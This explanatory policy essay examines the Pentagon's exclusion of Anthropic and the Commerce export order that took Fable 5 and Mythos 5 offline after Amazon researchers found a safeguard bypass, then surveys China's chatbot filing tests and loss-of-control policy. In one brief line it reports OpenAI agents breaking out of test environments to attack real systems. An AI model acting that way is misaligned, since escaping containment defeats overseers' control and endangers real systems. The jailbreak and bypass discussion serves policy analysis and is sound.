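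Unless the full court steps in, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. A permanent injunction from the California court blocks the wider measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A defence contractor can therefore use Claude to run its payroll, for example, but may have to remove it from a Pentagon project if a contracting officer says so in writing.

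### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day the government broke with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's published account, it accepted use for all lawful purposes but kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The weapons limit applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI later added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

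The difference would matter if the Pentagon changed its policy, which it has the power to do. Current policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same after such a change, while OpenAI's would have weakened along with the policy.

OpenAI seems to have kept more practical control, however. It said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff. Anthropic had stricter wording but no way to see whether the military was following it. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

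Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, safety systems like OpenAI's might also count as manipulation if they stopped a model from doing what the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI is at less risk mainly because the Pentagon agreed to those systems.

Less is public about the other developers' terms. The press reported in February that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and his January memo gave new suppliers little opportunity to raise them.

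### Who should decide

The government argues that elected officials rather than a supplier should decide which lawful uses of a weapon or computer system the military needs. Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president. Even if Anthropic's two limits seem reasonable, the next company might refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Joel Thayer, 2026) argues that the military can't be sure a vital system will be available if a supplier controls its lawful military uses.

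That uncertainty could get people killed. The crew of a missile-defence system, for instance, may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time to consult a contract. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in approving operations, but a general could reasonably object even to that role.

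Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions. It objects to autonomous weapons because it thinks Claude isn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision and might fire when it shouldn't. The government's lawyers also questioned the model's reliability, calling it a "black box", but they were worried that it might refuse to fire when it should. Both worries are reasons to keep a person in charge.

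Anthropic argues that lawful use is too low a standard for surveillance because the law was written before AI made mass analysis easy. For example, officials can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. Combining millions of those records with people's web browsing and social contacts would take a huge number of analysts, but an AI system could do it quickly. Each purchase might be legal even if the result was a file on almost every American.

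Congress could settle both issues by passing a law, which would answer the government's complaint that a company is making public policy. Until it does, how much Anthropic's refusal constrains the Pentagon depends on how easily the Pentagon can replace Claude. If it has good alternatives, Anthropic is only declining to sell a service. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. If Claude is much better than its rivals or built into many contractors' products, the refusal comes closer to a veto. The government's own behaviour is mixed evidence of how replaceable Claude is. Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers, but by April other parts of the government were working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

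### Whether a state with power will use it for safety

The dispute is clear evidence against the fifth premise of the argument for state authority, at least as a general rule. The Pentagon had a lot of power over Anthropic and used it to try to remove two safeguards. Its actions would be easier to defend if it had offered binding limits of its own to replace them. Instead, Hegseth's January memo put the new contract clause under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

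One dispute can't show how often governments behave this way. The Pentagon also tested Claude before using it, and its fear that a model would fail in battle was a kind of safety concern. The administration restricted Anthropic's models in June over a suspected danger from outside users, and in November it said it had agreed with China that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The administration may object less to limits on military AI than to letting a company set them.

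A government can care about how other people use AI and still resist limits on its own use. The argument that state control makes AI safer therefore looks weakest when the state is the user. State uses include some of the most dangerous ones, since a leader planning a coup would want both mass surveillance and weapons that don't depend on soldiers' consent.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also affect safeguards at other companies. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider it. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. No developer is known to have weakened a model because of the ruling, and companies can still sell the public a more restricted version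 than they sell the military. But a developer that trains a model to refuse a military task now risks losing its Pentagon work, so it has a reason to leave the refusal out without being asked.

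## The export order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Pentagon had spent the winter trying to remove two of Anthropic's safeguards, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department decided that the company's safeguards were too weak. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. This is the clearest case so far of a government halting a released AI model for a stated security reason. It is also the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

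### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that redirect requests about hacking and some other dangerous subjects to an older model, Opus 4.8. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws in software.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times about the planned launch and nobody objected. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

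Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading model. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

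At 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model and threatening civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

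Lutnick's order let Americans and lawful permanent residents keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check which users qualified. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that it might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it too. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline, returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

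The government kept some influence after the export order was no longer in force. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with officials to give Mythos 5 to more of its American and foreign partners. Anthropic had good reason to wait for the officials' agreement.

### Whether using a model is an export

The government did not publish Lutnick's letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Early commentators had to infer the order's legal grounds, which are now known. Some of the facts behind the order still have to be inferred.

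Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, a private licence notice that Commerce had used fairly often to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that these letters often came before broader public rules. The earlier letters covered physical goods and specific customers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

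Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

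The main legal difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, while the model stays on a server. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau said that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

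Commerce could reply that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct the original code from it.

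Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained the information needed to build, say, a cyberweapon. That would justify controls on such answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves.

The second difficulty is that the order cut off users such as Canadian accountants, even though the regulation behind it concerns Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Lutnick also did not explain what a military intelligence service might do with the models.

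Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had skipped a required step. They wrote in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) that the 2018 law calls for consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce controls an emerging technology. In July the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no such review had taken place and none was required. He explained that, unlike licences, is-informed letters don't need sign-off from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). His explanation answers the question for the military intelligence regulation, but not clearly for the provision on emerging technologies.

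Lawyers disagree about how weak the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein called its legal framework plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court had very little time to rule while they were in force.

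### What the government said it feared

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest early account of the government's case. He said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

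Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed nothing special. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models, could also reproduce the one piece of attack code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outside experts also supported it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and said the researchers had asked the sort of questions network defenders ask every day. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

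That argument is strong for what the researchers found but weaker for what they might have found next. Fable 5 has Mythos's hacking skills behind its safeguards, so officials could reasonably have worried that a small hole in those safeguards would lead to a bigger one. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, though none had turned up by the end of June.

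The bypass also can't explain the whole order, because it concerned Fable's safeguards and Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Fear of foreign intelligence services is a more plausible reason for that restriction. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations due to get the earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more after officials approved it. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

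Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If either report is right, Amazon's warning may have settled an argument already under way inside the government.

Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that does such evaluations. His account is open to doubt because less than a day passed between Jassy's call with Bessent and the 90-minute ultimatum, which is very little time to study a new bypass. CAISI may have assessed the model before its launch, but Anthropic says the centre has since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers didn't think the original safeguards were poor. Commerce could resolve the question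 by publishing a summary of the evaluation.

### Amazon as informant

Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is one of the company's largest investors. It has invested $13 billion since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. This makes its warning more credible in one way, because it stood to lose money if the government overreacted. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, so its interests were mixed.

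It is unclear whether the government asked for Amazon's help. Fortune (2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico that officials had requested feedback on the model, but Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised it in passing. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Under earlier proposals, cloud companies would help governments mostly by monitoring their customers, for example by recording who rents enough computing power to train a large model. Amazon instead tested a supplier's product and told officials about a weakness. A cloud company is well placed to do this because it has skilled security staff and early access to the models it sells. Amazon's researchers took two days to find the weakness, which Anthropic, the government and outside testers had either missed or considered unimportant during thousands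 of hours of testing.

But a private informant decides what to report and whom to tell. Axios' account doesn't name the five other companies that called officials, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them competes with Anthropic. A company that wanted to hurt a rival could look for a bypass just after the rival releases a model, and would probably find one because every current model has some bypass. It could then take the bypass straight to the White House.

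Developers may also become more careful about whom they let test their models. Security researchers normally report a flaw so that the company can fix it, but a company has less reason to welcome a report that could get its product banned. Anthropic still opened a new programme after the shutdown for researchers to submit bypasses of Fable 5. For the programme to keep working, officials would need a way to check a tip before acting on it, such as having CAISI repeat the test on several models.

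### What changed before the models came back

The only technical change either side has described is a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic trained it to recognise the technique in Amazon's report and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

This figure doesn't cover other techniques, and even with this one, a persistent attacker might get through. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic's monitoring might catch the attacker first, and the company says the answers that slip through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

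Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help with the testing.
- It will tell them quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research.

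These could do more for safety than the classifier, because they apply to future models. But they aren't legal duties, and some continue work Anthropic was already doing with the government.

Commerce has said much less. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for the trusted partners and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. When he lifted the controls, he said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. The word "approve" is striking because the administration had ruled out compulsory licensing four weeks earlier. In neither statement did Lutnick identify a test that Fable 5 had failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June.

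Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's bypass would presumably score low on the first two but might score higher on the others, since Anthropic called it simple. The company hasn't said how the four scores would combine, which would determine whether a case like this counted as serious.

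### Whether the order made anyone safer

The direct benefit was probably small. For 18 days criminals couldn't use Fable 5, but they could use other models that found the same flaws. The new classifier closed one narrow gap, and Anthropic could have trained it while the model stayed online. The best argument for the shutdown is that officials didn't yet know how serious the bypass was, and a pause is a sensible precaution while someone finds out. That would justify a few days, but it is harder to see why finding out took more than two weeks, especially since Anthropic had already begun the comparison with weaker models on the first evening.

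The export order may have had more effect as a threat. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to act until it was forced to, and the company's promises of 30 June are broader than anything it had offered publicly before the order. Kessler told Congress that other developers now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing procedure in Trump's June order. If the threat leads developers to hand over their models earlier, testers may catch a dangerous one before release. But it also gives developers a reason to hide flaws they find themselves.

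The order also took tools away from defenders. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories of the open letter think the ban hurt them more than attackers, who have other tools. Their argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Fable already sent many security questions to Opus 4.8, which never went offline, and some professionals had complained that Fable was too cautious for routine defensive work. Mythos 5 was the model that could find previously unknown flaws, and most of the people who lost access to it for two weeks or more were protecting important systems. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired in that time.

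The government singled out one company. An official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos, which is a legitimate reason to treat it differently. But the bypass worked no better than asking another model directly, and the administration was still fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns" were behind it.

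However, officials lifted the order once technical talks made progress, and they pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month. These actions look more like alarm about hacking than a plan to ruin Anthropic. Hostility may still explain why officials gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI a request.

The longest-lasting effect may be on foreign customers, who now have more reason to choose open-weight models that Washington can't switch off. CEPA argues that the US helped make these models attractive, though Chinese models also appeal because of their low price.

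Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced two weeks after Fable's return, shows what that shift could mean for safety. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes tests that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July. Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. On a separate set of 41 hacking tasks, it never achieved the most serious result, which the best closed models reached on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, whereas Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its own safeguards.

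A customer who moves from Fable 5 to Kimi K3 therefore gets a model that is worse at hacking but has looser restraints, running where neither Anthropic nor any government can monitor it. One customer's move makes little difference, because the weights are already public. But if enough customers move, open-weight developers will have more money and more reason to catch up.

### The blocking power Anthropic would accept

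Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law. Two days before the order, Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

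| | The June order | The power Anthropic and Amodei described |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export rules, stretched to cover remote use | A law written for AI releases |
| Evidence | No details in the letter; a spoken account of a bypass | Technical facts and a third party's assessment |
| Who it covers | One company | Every frontier developer, on equal terms |
| Protection against abuse | A lawsuit after the fact | Built-in measures against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |
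| How a ban ends | No published criteria | A clear and transparent process |

Under the second column, the government would have had to say what Fable 5 could do that other models couldn't, which by Anthropic's account would have been difficult. The government might have found it easier to prove that Mythos was diverted to foreign intelligence services, and that would have called for a narrower remedy, such as removing one telecommunications company from the list of partners.

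Anthropic's principles leave some hard questions unanswered. The company hasn't said how much risk would justify a ban, and any company naturally prefers a standard its own models would meet. Full transparency would also be a mistake while a bypass still worked, so a regulator might have to publish its conclusion without describing the bypass.

The biggest problem with a careful process is speed. If someone found a universal jailbreak on a Friday afternoon, a process that took a month would be useless, while Lutnick's letter worked in under five hours. A law could keep that speed by allowing a provisional order on preliminary evidence, as the FRONTIER Act would. The order could lapse after a few days unless independent testers confirmed the danger. In June, the testers could have started with Anthropic's test, which checked whether a weaker model could do the same thing.

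## China: registration, testing and party guidance

The US Commerce Department had to stretch its export rules to take Fable 5 offline, whereas China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has a standing procedure for deciding whether the public can use a chatbot. Since August 2023, companies have had to register such services with the CAC through a process called filing, which in practice requires its approval before launch. The procedure grew out of earlier rules for online content and mainly tests the content of a model's answers. Beijing has only recently begun to write rules for AI that escapes human control.

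### Taking a chatbot through filing

The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set the main duties for a company in China that offers the public a chatbot built on its own language model. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". An earlier draft required an assessment from everyone offering generative AI to the public (Library of Congress 2023). The final wording is narrower, but officials apply it to nearly every public chatbot and image generator.

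If the start-up built its chatbot on a model someone else had already filed, it would need only a lighter registration, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, which helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market. If it used its model only for research or inside the company, the 2023 measures wouldn't apply.

Because the start-up trained its own model, it has to file twice. It files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The algorithm filing is largely a formality. The service filing is harder, and the best account of it is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. For this filing, the company submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for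 labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, gives the sizes and pass marks for these tests.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
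| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

Eight of the 31 risks fall under "socialist core values". They include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and health. The remaining two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

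A company can't pass the test by training its chatbot to avoid politics, because the questions the chatbot should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Its answers on these subjects must be acceptable to the assessor.

The standard also bars a company from training on a data source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". The company must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it every week, and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make it misbehave.

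The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can pass despite failing badly on one of them. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions, the minimum, concern terrorism, and a model gives bad answers to all 50 but to no others. Its pass rate would be 97.5%. If it also answered all 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500 questions it should refuse, but refused the rest, its refusal rate would be 96%. The CAC's own testers might well reject such a model, but the published pass marks wouldn't require them to.

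Companies including DeepSeek, MiniMax, Baidu, and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped to draft the standard. It is formally only recommended, but it was written to support filing, so a company that ignores it will find approval harder to get. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

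Once the paperwork is ready, the start-up gives the provincial CAC test accounts so that officials can try the chatbot. If they dislike its answers, the company retrains it and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that content was the main concern but disagreed about whether provincial offices run the tests or just pass the documents on. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a digest of a WIRED article, says local offices forward applications to the central CAC for final approval.

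Scholars also disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, cites lawyers who say that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. But the interviews took place more than two years ago, and in August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to make filing cheaper for companies.

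The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government knows how many models it has held back. It had accepted 748 services by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 988 by 30 June 2026, according to AppInChina. That is 240 more in six months, or about two every working day. One lawyer said the CAC was already struggling to keep up in 2024, when the total was under 200.

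### Duties after launch

The Shanghai start-up's obligations continue once people are using its chatbot. It must stop any illegal output it finds, retrain the model and report the problem to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law and report those users. Inspectors can demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. Under the national standard, it updates its test questions every month and assesses the model again after any important upgrade. If it refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend the service.

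Separate labelling rules have also applied since September 2025. In many situations, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a label that people can see or hear. The files must also carry a hidden label in their metadata. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator has punished several apps for labelling violations, including ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image generator Jimeng AI.

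An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added the law's first mention of AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not require models to pass a test. The amendment also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is small for Alibaba or ByteDance.

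If the start-up wanted its chatbot to act as a friend or partner, it would face another set of rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that these cover services offering continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, study tools or work assistants. The provider must:

- send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC before launch, and another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users;
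- never offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and get a guardian's consent before offering children under 14 any other companion service;
- contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems likely to attempt suicide or suffer a major financial loss;
- remind users who show signs of addiction how long they have been talking, every two hours.

App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before they list it. This may matter more than the fines, which are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), because a company could afford the fine but would struggle to find users if no store carried its app.

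### Pressure without a published order

Officials use filing to control which products reach the public. They have several other ways to influence a company's other decisions, such as which chips it buys or whether it sells itself to an American rival. Public evidence about these channels is uneven.

Communist Party organisations within companies are the most common channel for party guidance. Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for these organisations to operate, and party rules call for one wherever at least three members work. A large AI developer will therefore normally have employees who answer to the party as well as to the chief executive. How often they influence decisions about models isn't publicly known.

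The state also holds golden shares in some technology companies. Company records show that a state-backed investor took 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing in 2021. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary held licences for some of ByteDance's media apps, so the purpose was probably to control content. The director could presumably also pass on officials' concerns about AI, but the public record doesn't show whether that has happened.

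Officials can also summon a company's managers. In July 2025 the CAC said it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips. Under the companion rules, if a service poses a significant safety risk, the authorities may interview its legal representative or a senior executive, and the company must then fix the problem.

Evidence on chip purchases and travel is weaker. Press reports in 2025 said that officials had told large technology companies to stop ordering certain Nvidia chips and had advised leading AI executives to avoid the United States. Some DeepSeek employees also reportedly had to hand in their passports. The government published no order in any of these cases, so it is hard to tell an instruction from strong advice. A ban on Nvidia chips could slow Chinese AI development, but its aim would probably be to help Chinese chipmakers rather than to make models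 safer.

The record of state control is clearer for foreign takeovers. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders. Manus had already moved its headquarters to Singapore, but China's commerce ministry still announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfers and overseas investment.

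The ministry has since claimed a broader power. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, and it required companies to start registering exports of them immediately, while it was still consulting on the draft. Registration applies when a foreign entity gains ownership or control of Chinese technology, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so it seems to cover a sale like that of Manus. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that came with an interim registration system.

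Twenty-three of the 40 technologies in China's draft export curbs concern AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Running such a model overseas would count as an export. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", but the draft also covers solar panels and gene therapies, where China has a commercial lead to protect.

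The draft would do little to restrict open-weight models. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for some other open-source exports. Requiring a strict licence to publish weights could have been an important safety measure, but would also have hurt the companies that have won foreign users by giving their models away.

### Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

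China's binding rules are strictest about political content. They also do a lot to protect children and offer some protection against fraud, since labels can help people recognise a faked voice or video. They address catastrophic risks much less.

| Risk | Main Chinese measure | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Banned political content | Filing tests and continuous monitoring | Binding, with checks before and after launch |
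| Fraud and deception | Labels on AI-generated content | Binding |
| Harm to minors | Companion rules, including the ban on virtual partners | Binding |
| Help with biological weapons | AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance |
| Help with cyberattacks | General cybersecurity and criminal law; the framework | The laws bind users and companies, but set no test of a model's hacking skills |
| Loss of control | The framework; a May 2026 policy on AI agents | Guidance and general duties, with a compulsory standard still in draft |

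The 31 risks in the filing standard don't explicitly include biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. A tester could ask about a pathogen under "terrorism" or "endangering national security", but the standard doesn't require it. Filing also measures whether a model gives a bad answer, not how much harm it could do. A model with no knowledge of virology would get the same mark as one with extensive knowledge that refuses to answer.

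Chinese officials know about these dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, discusses the risks that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of AI. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* says the framework also covers the risk that advanced AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. Mills reports that version 3.0 followed in September 2026 and extended the framework to AI agents and open-source models. Version 2.0 is guidance and sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

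In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed AI safety commitments, promising to test their models for dangers, maintain safety teams and support research on frontier risks. These promises resemble the ones American companies made to the White House and have the same weakness, which is that each company mostly decides for itself whether it has kept them.

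China's closest thing to a frontier-safety duty is a policy on AI agents that the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. This requirement is hard to enforce because almost any improvement would satisfy it. China has also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, according to the same report. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

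*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project to build a safety benchmark for large models, which covers more familiar problems such as data leaks and false answers. Measures issued in March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work. Some high-risk projects, which Latham & Watkins describe as those affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health, also need review by outside experts.

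In early November officials described plans for wider standards covering development to deployment, along with legislation on important uses of AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary that cites Bloomberg, says the reports gave no timetable. The standards could change China's rules considerably, but nothing China is known to have adopted by then required a developer to show that a frontier model was safe from biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control before using it.

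Tse said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Recent official statements fit this. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned about frontier models breaking out of test environments and attacking real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Less than two weeks later the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about the danger that American models posed to China's critical infrastructure. Wang's warning is a reason to supervise Chinese laboratories more closely, while Chen's could also be a reason to help them catch up.

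### Whether Beijing could stop a dangerous project

China's record with other technology companies makes it plausible that it could halt a dangerous AI project faster than any other country could, as many people assume. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, four days after the company had listed in New York. Neither company had much chance of persuading a court to suspend the order.

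An AI developer would be at least as exposed. Officials could close its chatbot, summon its founders, tell its cloud provider to cut it off, or do all three at once. The Cairo Review notes that the government is pushing state-owned companies to build more computing platforms, and that the current five-year plan calls for national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. As more training runs take place on those platforms, Beijing needs to persuade fewer people in order to stop one.

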